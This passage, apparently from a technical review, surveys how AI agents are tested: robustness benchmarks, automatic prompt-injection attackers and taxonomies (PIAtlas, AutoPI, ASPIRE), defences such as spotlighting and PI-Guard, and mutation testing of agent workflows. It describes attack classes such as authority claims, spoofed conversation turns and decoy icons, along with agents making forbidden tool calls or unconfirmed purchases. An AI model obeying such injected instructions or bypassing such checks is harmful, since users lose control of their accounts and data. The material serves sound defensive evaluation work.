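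Agents completed an average of 45.4% of tasks after a typing error and 43.1% after using the wrong button or menu item, but only 12.7% after working on the wrong file, slide or range of cells. Using the wrong button often has a visible effect, while neat work in the wrong file can look like progress.

The mistakes came from other agents, so the agent under test might never have made them. It also had to continue from a history it did not produce, which may be harder than correcting its own work.

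### What the benchmarks cover together

The benchmarks categorise disturbances differently, so adding up their categories would count some disturbances twice. The grid below is this reference's own comparison of the five screen-based benchmarks above and AgentHijack, Sun and colleagues' desktop benchmark, whose disturbances include stray clicks, minimised windows and login checks.

The columns are stages of the agent's loop. A disturbance affects seeing if it hides or alters what the agent needs to see, and it affects choosing if it changes which action is right. It affects acting if an action no longer has its usual effect, and it affects recovering if the agent loses progress or ends up somewhere unintended.

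| Disturbance | Seeing | Choosing | Acting | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups and permission requests | GUI-Robust, AgentHijack, RealGUINoise | D-GARA, StressWeb | RealGUINoise | D-GARA |
| Changed layout, text or resolution | AgentHijack, StressWeb, RealGUINoise | None | None | None |
| Delays and failed actions | GUI-Robust, RealGUINoise | GUI-Robust | GUI-Robust, StressWeb | None |
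| Unusual controls and misleading labels | None | StressWeb, RealGUINoise | StressWeb, RealGUINoise | None |
| Lost connections, logins and captchas | GUI-Robust | GUI-Robust, D-GARA, AgentHijack | AgentHijack | None |
| Crashes, minimised windows and stray clicks | AgentHijack | None | D-GARA | D-GARA, AgentHijack |
| The agent's own mistakes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | GUI-RobustEval |
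| Two disturbances at once | None | None | None | None |

Of the 24 cells in the first six rows, nine have tests in several benchmarks, seven have tests in only one, and eight have none. These counts involve some judgement, because they rely on how each paper describes its disturbances, and some of RealGUINoise's 42 types could fit in more than one cell.

Recovering has the most gaps, with four of its six cells empty. For example, none of the benchmarks has a category for a login session that expires halfway through a form and deletes what the agent has typed. The row for changed layouts is also sparse. A button might move between the agent's screenshot and its click, or a redesign might put a command in a different menu. TimeWarp, which has six versions of each website, comes closest to testing the redesign.

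Results from a neighbouring cell are a poor substitute for a missing test. *AgentPerturb* varied the information that agents received and found that changes to the same source, such as the user's message, tended to harm performance on similar tasks. But each combination of source and type of change still affected a different set of tasks.

The largest gap is in the last row, combined disturbances. Yang et al. and Bai et al. both list these as future work. AgentHijack applies its disturbances one at a time. D-GARA pairs some tasks with more than one interruption but reports results for each category separately. None of the six studies measures whether two disturbances together cause failures that neither causes alone.

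*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) suggests that combined hazards can cause failures that single hazards do not. It tested 16 models with four kinds of hazard, including faults and injected instructions, separately and then together. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these were probably due to chance, and the figure does not apply directly to everyday disturbances because injected instructions are attacks. Agents will still meet combinations of disturbances in ordinary use, for instance when a notification appears while a page is loading. Pairwise testing is one way to choose which combinations to test.

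## Can one measure how many kinds of attack have been tried?

An attack success rate measures how often an attacker succeeds, but not in how many different ways. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared several automatic attackers on the same agent. The one with the highest success rate, Climbing the Hill, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, but more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim to authority. If the developers fixed that weakness, the success rate might fall sharply, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent could resist other kinds of attack.

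### A list of attack techniques

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), present PIAtlas, a list that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. They hold the attacker's request fixed, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They identify six features the attacker could change and treat each as a class.

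| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model judges the request | 4 | 13 |
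| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | 18 |

The total is 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, including one that AutoPI adds to the published list. A claim to authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, and text formatted to look like a system message counts as structural spoofing. One attack can combine several classes. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal, where the text appears and how the attacker found it.

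### Working through the list

AutoPI is an automatic attacker that uses PIAtlas both to plan its search and to score it. Damianakis and Psounis ran it mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. AutoPI attacks a scenario as follows:

1. It tries a fixed attack, the seed, that comes with the benchmark.
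2. In the explore phase, a language model writes one short attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques. The model knows the user's task, the attacker's goal and the definition of the sub-technique.
3. In the exploit phase, a judge model reads the record of each failed attack and diagnoses the failure. The writing model then produces up to three new versions in the same style.

This allows 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, though AutoPI stops at the first success. Real attackers rarely know the user's exact task or get hundreds of tries, so the results are not an estimate of everyday risk.

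At each level of the list, coverage is

(items with at least one successful attack) ÷ (all items)

Claude Opus 5.5 labels the first successful attack in each scenario without being told which sub-technique AutoPI had specified. It labels each attack three times, and a label normally counts if at least two of the three match.

The table gives the results against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. Climbing the Hill trains its attacking model by trial and error, PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo has a language model repeatedly rewrite its attacks.

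| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, all phases | 42.9% | 6 of 6 | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |
| AutoPI, reworking the seed only | 68.2% | 5 of 6 | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 of 6 | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 of 6 | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without the office suite | 5 of 6 | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |

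The full version of AutoPI succeeded with 91% of the techniques, while the other methods succeeded with at most 65%, even though Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios. The two versions of AutoPI show the same trade-off between the number of scenarios broken and the variety of techniques that succeed. Reworking a good seed breaks more scenarios, but 99% of the resulting successes keep at least one of the seed's techniques.

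AutoPI has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. To check for this, they compared equal samples of 98 successes per attacker, and AutoPI still led, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. They also measured how different the attacks were without using PIAtlas, by converting each text into numbers that represent its style or meaning. By this measure, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over all scenarios, but AutoPI led on the scenarios that the seed could not break. AutoPI's attacks do seem more varied, but by less than the counts of 31 and 22 techniques suggest.

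The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small but current model from Anthropic, rest on very few successes. AutoPI broke six of the 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run. AutoPI covered five classes and nine techniques, Climbing the Hill four classes and seven techniques, PIMiner two classes and four techniques, and AutoDojo one class and one technique. For these results, a label counted only if all three labelling runs agreed.

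Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate is 20% to 50% higher than its rivals' and its class coverage 25% to 400% higher. But the seed alone broke four scenarios and covered three classes and five techniques. AutoPI's lead comes from two further successes, too few to rank the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis did not test stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because of the cost.

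### What an untested class can hide

Damianakis and Psounis argue that leaving out a class can only make an agent look more robust than it is. Let *R*_c be the share of scenarios that the agent survives against the best possible attacker who uses only class *c*. If *S* is the set of classes tested and *C* is the set of all classes, then

min(*R*_c for *c* in *S*) ≥ min(*R*_c for *c* in *C*)

Suppose an agent survives at least 85% of scenarios against each of five classes of attack but only 60% against a sixth. A tester who tries only the first five will report a worst result of 85% or more, when the worst result across all six is 60%. Adding a class can lower the worst result but never raise it.

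As evidence that the gap can be large, they cite Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with the attacker given 150 attempts at each. It withstood the attacker in only 36% when the attacker could use only turn injection, a kind of structural spoofing that fakes a new turn in the conversation.

These figures also show a problem that the inequality does not cover. If the first attacker was free to use turn injection, it must have spent too many attempts on less effective techniques, because an ideal version of it would have done at least as well as the restricted one. Allowing an attacker to use a technique is therefore no evidence that it tested the technique properly, and a tester who wants that evidence has to set aside attempts for each technique.

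Even the result for the most effective class of attack can understate the danger, because a real attacker can use different classes in different scenarios. If one class breaks the agent in 30% of scenarios and another breaks it in a different 30%, the agent survives 70% of scenarios against either class alone but only 40% against an attacker who uses both.

The coverage score does not measure *R*_c. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill both get the maximum score for covering six classes, but each succeeded only once with scenario framing, while AutoPI succeeded 16 times. Testers therefore also need a success rate for each class.

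### Searching for new vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a different unit of coverage, the combination of a harmful consequence, an attack method and a place where outside content appears. One such combination is an unauthorised email caused by a fake action item in a calendar event. A combination counts as a vulnerability once one test succeeds.

ASPIRE first reads the agent's tool descriptions and draws a graph of routes from outside content to harmful actions. As testing proceeds, it marks each link as untested, supported, blocked or conditional. One component, Explore, looks for consequences that no test has yet achieved. Another, Exploit, repairs near misses and tries known vulnerabilities in new places. In each of eight rounds, both propose up to eight tests, and a separate model writes the attack and a harmless user request that should lead the agent to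 it.

He and colleagues also ran each component alone. Exploit had a higher success rate than Explore (45.5% against 40.0%) but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while Explore found 81. Together they found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%. A team choosing between the two by success rate alone would have picked Exploit, which found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as Explore. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Exploit, because on its own it could use only ideas from the initial reading of the tools.

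Success rates and vulnerability counts can also rank defences differently. He and colleagues tested three defences. Spotlighting marks outside content as untrusted, PI-Guard is a model that detects injections, and MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see which actions do not depend on that task.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities | Working methods |
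|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. No defence eliminated any of the six methods. Because ASPIRE chooses its tests as it goes, some of the differences may come from where it happened to search.

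A count of kinds also ignores how evenly the successes are spread. He and colleagues measure this with normalised entropy. If a share *p*_k of the vulnerabilities belongs to kind *k*, and there are *K* kinds, the score is

−Σ *p*_k ln *p*_k ÷ ln *K*

The score ranges from 0, when all results are of one kind, to 1, when all kinds are equally common. Suppose two searches each find four kinds of harm. If each kind makes up a quarter of the first search's results, that search scores 1. If one kind makes up 97% of the second search's results and the others 1% each, that search scores 0.12. ASPIRE's score for consequences was 0.90 when Gemini 3.7 Flash planned the attacks and 0.59 when the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did.

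### Tried, or succeeded?

A line of code counts as covered once a test runs it, whether or not the test finds a bug. AutoPI and ASPIRE, by contrast, count only successful attacks, so their scores fall when the agent becomes more robust, even if the testing is just as thorough.

The two AutoPI experiments show the effect. Coverage was 91% of techniques against Qwen3.6-35B and 26% against Haiku 5.5. But AutoPI broke so few of the Haiku scenarios that it tried the whole list of techniques in almost all of them, so attempted coverage was probably close to 100%. The Haiku experiment also had fewer scenarios and a stricter labelling rule, which explain part of the drop.

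A low score can also come from a weak attacker. AutoPI failed against Qwen3.6-35B with only three techniques, fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal, and at least one rival succeeded with each. All 34 techniques could therefore break this agent, and AutoPI's three failures reflect the limits of its search. One limit is that it stops at the first success, so techniques late in the order get fewer chances.

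ASPIRE's success rate against the same agent on AgentDojo also depended on the attacking model. It was 52.4% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 23.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ASPIRE produced harm through only 52 of the 90 tools that can change something, for example by sending a message. Many of the gaps arose, according to He and colleagues, because some tools work only after several earlier steps. For the other 38 tools, the score alone doesn't show whether the tool is safe or the attacker never reached it.

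Reporting attempted coverage as well would help, as it did in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's tests of forbidden tools. For attacks, though, it is harder to decide what counts as an attempt:

- **The attack may not use the intended technique.** When AutoPI's explore phase broke a scenario on AgentDojo, the successful text showed the requested sub-technique in only 73% of cases.
- **The attacking model may refuse to write it.** On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, AutoPI got no usable text for 24% of its explore-phase attempts because the model declined some of the attacker's goals.
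- **The agent may never read it.** This happened in some of Jin and colleagues' phone tests.

A tester should therefore count an attempt only after checking both the written attack and the record of the run. Damianakis and Psounis labelled only successful attacks. Their full AgentDojo experiment took about 305,000 runs, so labelling every failure would take much more work. Labelling a random sample of failures would give an estimate.

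ASPIRE comes closer to a complete record. Its final map separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failures and untested combinations, and He and colleagues do not treat a failed attack as proof of safety. A tester can judge an attacker's strength by running it with the same budget against an agent with known weaknesses. If the attacker succeeds with 30 techniques on that agent but only three on a new one, the result is much stronger evidence about the new agent's robustness than if it succeeds with three on both.

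Another flaw of counting successes is that it gives higher scores to attacks that combine many techniques. AgentDojo's seed is a single template, but it counts as three classes and five techniques. On IPI Arena, each successful PIMiner attack had about five technique labels, while AutoPI's had fewer than two. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner therefore covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. Some of the techniques in a combined attack may have contributed nothing. To find out, the tester would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the attack.

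### How the list changes the score

How similar attackers look depends on how finely the list divides kinds of attack. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill all covered 100% of the classes, but 59%, 36% and 29% of the sub-techniques, respectively. A coarse list soon stops showing differences, just as ASPIRE's six methods stopped differing when all of them survived every defence. A very fine list can count small variations of one trick as separate kinds.

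*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) applied a different list to existing benchmarks. The list has 507 attack types, drawn from 932 security papers and arranged in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's targets: bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets around.

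The three main benchmarks in the audit cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%). HarmBench, which tests whether models will produce harmful content, covers four cells in the first row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover hidden instructions that hijack tools or steal information. None of the three covers service disruption, such as making a model run up huge costs.

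Iyer and colleagues say that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but their grid places InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the others.

The 25% figure also depends on counting all cells equally. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types it contains, the same benchmarks cover about 80%, because they concentrate on the attacks that researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, since how often researchers study an attack is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. But their list of attack types is also incomplete, as it omits hidden instructions that steal information, which two of the benchmarks test.

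AgentDojo looks much more complete under PIAtlas than under Iyer and colleagues' grid. Damianakis and Psounis found four of PIAtlas's six classes (67%) among AgentDojo's attack templates, whereas AgentDojo covers two of the grid's 24 cells (8%). The two figures are compatible because PIAtlas counts ways of building the attack text, while most of the grid's cells concern targets or defences that AgentDojo was never meant to test.

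SafeAudit, which Chen and colleagues built to find gaps in safety benchmarks, checks new cases against rules drawn from the benchmark itself, so it does not need a list of techniques. This helps developers because each gap points to a missing safeguard. However, nobody is attacking the agent in these tests, so the gaps do not represent untried kinds of attack.

Combining several lists makes full coverage much harder to reach. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants that keep memories and instructions between tasks. It uses nine kinds of risk, 12 attack strategies, two stages of attack and five kinds of stored file. Its program counts the test cases collected for each combination and favours combinations that have few. The resulting benchmark of 330 cases includes every risk, strategy and kind of file. But the four lists allow 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 combinations,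 so the benchmark can cover at most 31% of them.

### Who writes the list?

Damianakis and Psounis wrote both PIAtlas and the attacker that does best on it. They did, however, compare its six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes by other people, and found none that required a seventh class. But 709 of those categories had no place in PIAtlas because they described other things, such as the attacker's goal or where the text appears.

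How and where the malicious text is delivered also matters in practice. When Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks, they found that many used quite ordinary wording and relied on a delivery trick, such as hiding the text from human readers. In one of ASPIRE's tests, the malicious text was in the title of an empty Slack channel. A tester could try all 132 sub-techniques in message bodies and never find that weakness.

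PIAtlas also has rules for adding a class. The new class must work in a way that no existing class covers, and it must not fit as a technique within one. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources and call for a different kind of defence. These rules keep the list stable enough for comparisons. But a red team that invented a new kind of attack would get no credit for it until others had published it too, even though a good red team is supposed to find new attacks. Coverage scores should therefore come with a separate count of successful attacks that do not fit the list.

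Benchmarks can underrepresent even known attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks with 4,000 from a public contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the contest templates. Structural spoofing appeared in 35% and 76%, respectively. Most contest entries failed, so a technique's frequency in the contest doesn't indicate how well it worked.

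### Attacks on a screen

Most of these results come from agents that read text and call tools. PIAtlas covers only some of the ways to attack an agent that works through a screen.

| Attack on the screen | Place in PIAtlas |
|---|---|
| Readable instruction inside an image or pop-up | Classified by its words, with the image treated as a means of delivery |
| Ordinary-looking pop-up whose button leads somewhere harmful | Only the wording can be classified |
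| Decoy icon that attracts the agent's click | None, if the icon carries no instruction |
| Altered pixels with no readable message | Explicitly excluded |

The first row carries over fairly well, though a technique that works in an email may not work in a picture. The second row is harder to carry over. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses six pop-ups that look like human-verification checks, sign-in prompts or permission requests. It varies the text and the button's destination separately, so the same words can be harmless in one test and part of an attack in another. No classification of the words can tell the two apart.

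The attacks in the last two rows may contain no instruction to classify. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds decoy icons to screenshots and counts an attack as successful when the agent clicks outside the correct item. Its examples include failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. An agent that resists all 34 techniques in PIAtlas could still click the wrong icon. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) separates attacks that give the agent instructions from those that change how it interprets the page.

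Lists of attack types made for screens can be too coarse. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, has a single category for pop-up attacks. A language model writes each pop-up to suit the agent's last three screenshots, so the pop-ups can differ widely in wording, apparent source and subject. Yet one successful pop-up would mark the whole category as covered. A finer list could record the technique in the text, the type of screen element, its position and what happens after a click. Pairwise testing could keep the number of combinations manageable.

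## Can mutation testing show whether an agent's tests would notice a fault?

A test can reach an item on a coverage list without checking anything important there. In the airline workflow, a test passed even though an agent had turned garbled data into a plausible reply. Mutation testing looks for this weakness by planting a fault and seeing whether any test fails.

Mutation testing changes the system and keeps the tests the same, because the aim is to grade the tests. "Mutation" can also mean changing the test inputs, such as the wording of an attack, which some search programs do to find new failures in an unchanged agent.

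### Planting faults in a program

A mutant is a copy of the system with one small deliberate fault. A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of fault, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

Suppose a shopping program asks the customer to confirm any payment over £100, and all its prices are in whole pounds. A tester makes one payment of £20 and one of £500, and checks each time whether the program asked for confirmation. These two tests run every statement and both branches, so code coverage is 100%.

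| Mutant | Do the two tests kill it? |
|---|---|
| Never asks for confirmation | Yes, with the £500 payment |
| Asks only for payments under £100 | Yes, with either payment |
| Asks for payments of £100 or more | No, because only a £100 payment would reveal the change |
| Asks for payments of £101 or more | No, and no other test could |

The last mutant always behaves like the original, because "over £100" and "£101 or more" mean the same thing in whole pounds. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

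Mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here the score is 2 ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%. If the tests had clicked "confirm" at every prompt and checked only that the money left the account, they would have killed no mutants, though code coverage would still have been 100%.

### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Most real bugs are more complicated than a changed symbol. The case for mutation testing depends on the coupling effect, which *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) describes as a tendency for tests that reveal simple errors to reveal much more complex ones too. This claim is empirical, and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, who wrote the paper, saw no hope of proving it. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, explicitly states a related assumption that a competent programmer's faulty program is close to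 a correct one.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked the coupling effect against 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, which exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite with the extra test should also kill more mutants.

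It did so for 73% of the faults. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the extra test ran no new statements, so coverage did not reflect the improvement, but the mutation score still rose in 59% of those 258 pairs.

About 10% of the faults would have needed stronger or new operators, such as one that swaps two arguments in a function call. No obvious operator could represent the remaining 17%, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. An agent's bad decision seems closer to a wrong algorithm than to a mistyped symbol, so simple mutants may represent a smaller share of agents' faults.

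Just and colleagues also removed unreliable tests from their automatically generated suites until each suite passed five times in a row. Agent testers can't avoid unreliable results this way. An agent that succeeds at each test 90% of the time would pass a single test five times in a row only 59% of the time, and would almost never pass a suite of ten five times in a row.

### Faults on the screen

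Operators that change program code are awkward to use on websites, which often mix several programming languages. In *Mutation Analysis for Assessing End-to-End Web Tests*, Yandrapally and Mesbah instead change the page inside the browser. They read 250 bug reports from open-source web apps to learn how faults appear to users, then designed 16 operators that imitate those faults. They ran existing test suites for six apps against 300 mutants and excluded 22 mutants they judged equivalent.

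| What changes | Example | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | A link loses its destination | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Event handlers | A button does nothing, or does the wrong thing | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| Page structure | A form disappears or moves | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| Content | Text is missing or wrong | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| Style | An item is invisible or the wrong size | 21 of 119 (18%) |

The overall score was 20%, although the tests reached every altered element, either directly or through the page's scripts. The event-handler faults were among the most serious, but no test caught them. To detect a button that no longer works, a test has to press it and then check that something happened.

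Other researchers have written operators for particular technologies. Yandrapally and Mesbah cite earlier work that defined 18 operators for desktop Java interfaces. Augustin, Winkelmann and Kuchen found that web-specific operators produce fewer mutants than general ones, and that these are more realistic and harder to kill (*Mutation Operators for Mutation Testing of Angular Web Applications*, 2025).

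These operators change the app, which is only part of the test input, so none of them can show whether an agent's tests would detect a faulty agent. To find that out, the tester has to alter the agent.

### Fourteen ways to break a workflow

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied mutation testing to the ten workflows from their coverage study. Their 14 operators change the connections between agents and tools, or the agents' instructions.

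| Family | Operators | Example from the airline workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | Remove, redirect, reverse or add one | The triage agent can't pass on general questions |
| Tools | Remove or redirect access, rename a tool, or make it fail | The lookup tool returns an error |
| Restrictions | Remove, relax or add one | The question-answering agent may change seats |
| Agents | Remove one, swap two agents' instructions, or clear an agent's instructions | The seat-booking agent loses its instructions |

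An agent's replies vary from run to run, so a test can't kill a mutant just by getting a different answer. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria:

- The structural criterion looks for a change in which tools the agents used, which handovers they made or which forbidden tools they tried to use.
- The outcome criterion looks for a change in the order of steps, or in whether the agent completed the task or said it could not.
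- The safety criterion looks for a successful tool call that the original workflow forbids.

Each test ran three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test killed a mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs met the criterion. The experiment used 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini.

They compared four test suites. The full suite had a request for each of the 403 items on their coverage list, and the other three used only some of these requests.

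| Suite | What it tests | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agents within two handovers of the start, and their permitted tools | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| End-to-end | Each agent once, plus one permitted tool per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | A tenth of the items | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full | Every item, including every forbidden tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |

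The full suite gets a perfect score because of how Kahani and Bagherzadeh calculate it. They count a mutant only if at least one request for an item connected to the change killed it. The full suite contains all those requests, so it kills every mutant they count. They acknowledge this and present the suite as a reference point.

The calculation leaves out some possible failures. Under the structural criterion, it excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants because no request killed them. If all 101 were real faults, the full suite's score would be about 91%. The safety score also excludes ten mutants that gave an agent access to a forbidden tool, because the agent didn't use the tool in enough runs.

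The smaller suites' scores are more informative, but they don't measure real developers' tests, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh chose the requests by simple rules meant to imitate common practice. The full suite is also much larger than the others, about ten times the size of the random one, so its lead comes partly from running more tests. Measuring how much the choice of tests matters would require a random suite the same size as the developer suite.

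### The restriction that nobody missed

Removed restrictions were the hardest faults to notice. The three smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of them under the outcome criterion. These low rates are less alarming than they sound because removing a restriction in this experiment removed only the rule that blocked and recorded an attempt to use the tool. The agent still could not use the tool, and no removal led to a forbidden call.

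Relaxing a restriction is more dangerous because it adds the tool to the agent's permitted list. The smaller suites caught 49% to 62% of the mutants that do this. As in the coverage study, tests have to provoke the forbidden action to catch a mutant, and only the full suite does so for every restriction.

Both test suites also usually missed the removal of instructions. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh cleared an agent's instructions, the developer suite caught 38% of the mutants that counted and the random suite caught 27%. Developers often put safety rules in an agent's instructions, so a suite that can't detect missing instructions is a poor check on those rules.

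### When chance kills a mutant

Suppose an agent takes its usual route through a request 80% of the time, and the tester has recorded that route as the original behaviour. An identical copy of the agent would differ from the record in at least two of three runs 10.4% of the time. Across ten such tests, the chance of at least one false kill is 67%.

Three runs and a majority vote are therefore weak protection against killing a mutant by luck, and a larger suite has more chances to do so. This may partly explain why the random suite caught nearly half the structural mutants with a tenth of the requests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note the problem but give no false-kill rate. Testers could measure it by running the tests on the unchanged agent as if it were a mutant and counting how often they "kill" it.

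The majority vote causes the opposite problem for safety tests, where it can miss real changes. The original workflow always blocks forbidden calls, so a single successful call proves that something has changed. If a mutant makes a forbidden call in 20% of runs, three runs have a 49% chance of showing it at least once, but only a 10.4% chance of showing it at least twice, as the vote requires. When the original cannot commit a violation, safety tests should count a single violation as detecting the mutant.

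Under Bhardwaj's statistical definition, a test kills a mutant if its verdict changes, if the pass rate changes by a significant and sufficiently large amount, or if the distribution of the agent's outputs or steps changes significantly. This accounts for normal variation but needs many more runs. His sample-size formula gives about 69 runs of each version on a single test to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70%, and about 219 to detect a fall to 80%. These figures allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall.

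Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a long suite, since an identical copy would have a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests. The tester needs a stricter threshold for each test, which requires even more runs.

### A theorem that assumes the hard part

Bhardwaj also offers a theorem about regressions, changes that make an agent worse. If a suite's mutation score is at least *τ*, then

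P(the suite detects the regression) ≥ *τ*(1 − e^(−*δ*/*δ*₀))

Here *δ* is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and *δ*₀ is the average effect of one mutation. For example, a suite with a score of 80% would have at least a 69% chance of detecting a regression with twice the effect of an average mutation.

The proof assumes that every real regression is a chain of mutations from Bhardwaj's list, and that each mutation on its own produces a mutant that the suite has probability *τ* of killing, independently of the others. It also assumes that a suite able to kill any one of these mutants will detect the whole chain.

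With those assumptions, the exponential term is unnecessary. A chain has at least one link, and the suite catches that link with probability *τ*, so the chance of detecting the regression is at least *τ*. If real faults are like the mutants, then, a suite that catches 80% of the mutants will catch at least 80% of the faults. Whether they are alike is an empirical question, which Just and colleagues investigated with 357 real faults.

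The guarantee can fail when the test suite lacks the inputs that would expose a regression. Suppose a model update makes an agent obey instructions in calendar invitations, and the suite contains no invitations. The suite might still kill every mutant on the list. By the theorem, it would then have at least a 95% chance of detecting a regression with three times the average effect, but it would have no chance of detecting this one, however large its effect.

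Independence is also doubtful, because a suite that never checks whether the agent asked for permission will miss every fault that affects permission, however many occur together.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling effect for agents at scale. His experiments include 750 runs labelled as mutation analysis, but he reports no mutation score from them. The agents in his comparison of testing methods passed every task, so the comparison did not test whether a suite with a high mutation score detects drops in the success rate.

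### What would a mutant of a computer-use agent be?

Bhardwaj's operators change an agent's prompt, tools, model or context (the text it has to work with). Some of them apply to agents that work through a screen, but testing those agents also requires introducing faults in what they see and in the software that carries out their clicks. The table lists some possibilities.

| Mutant | How the fault could arise | A test that might kill it |
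|---|---|---|
| No confirmation before a purchase | A developer shortens the instructions | Request a purchase and check that the agent paused before paying |
| A loosened permission | The agent runs under an account with too many rights | Give it a task that tempts it to use the extra rights |
| A cropped screenshot | The program resizes the screen image incorrectly | Use a task whose button is in the missing area |
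| A weaker model | The company switches to a cheaper one | Use tasks that only the stronger model can complete |
| No filter for hidden instructions | An update turns the filter off | Repeat an attack that the filter used to stop |

The missing confirmation and the loosened permission are realistic faults that ordinary benchmarks could easily miss. If the agent buys the right item without asking, the final screen may look the same as if the user had confirmed the purchase, and a test that checks only the end state will pass.

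The number of runs needed to detect the missing step depends on where the original rule was. If the original program blocked payment until the user pressed a button, a single payment without that press proves the fault. If the rule was only an instruction to the model, the original agent may sometimes skip the confirmation too, so the tester has to compare how often each version skips it.

Cropping a screenshot is a realistic mutation if it reproduces an actual resizing error, such as losing the bottom strip of the screen. Cropping a random area is less informative. A cropping mutant will behave like the original on any task that doesn't need the missing area, so if it survives, that may mean only that the suite never uses that part of the screen.

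A weaker model makes a poor mutant, even though companies do replace models. Mutation testing relies on small changes, and a new model can change every decision at once. A suite could kill this mutant with one hard spreadsheet task and still have no test for unauthorised payments. A new model may also be better at some tasks, so a change in the results doesn't always indicate a fault. One of Bhardwaj's operators rewords the prompt with synonyms. A robust agent should behave the same afterwards, so a surviving mutant may reflect the agent's robustness rather than a gap in the tests.

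Turning off the filter would help a tester grade a red team's attacks. If the attack success rate rises sharply, the attacks can at least reveal the loss of that defence. If it stays the same, either the attacks are too weak or the filter wasn't stopping anything. The tester can tell which by adding an attack that the filter is known to block.

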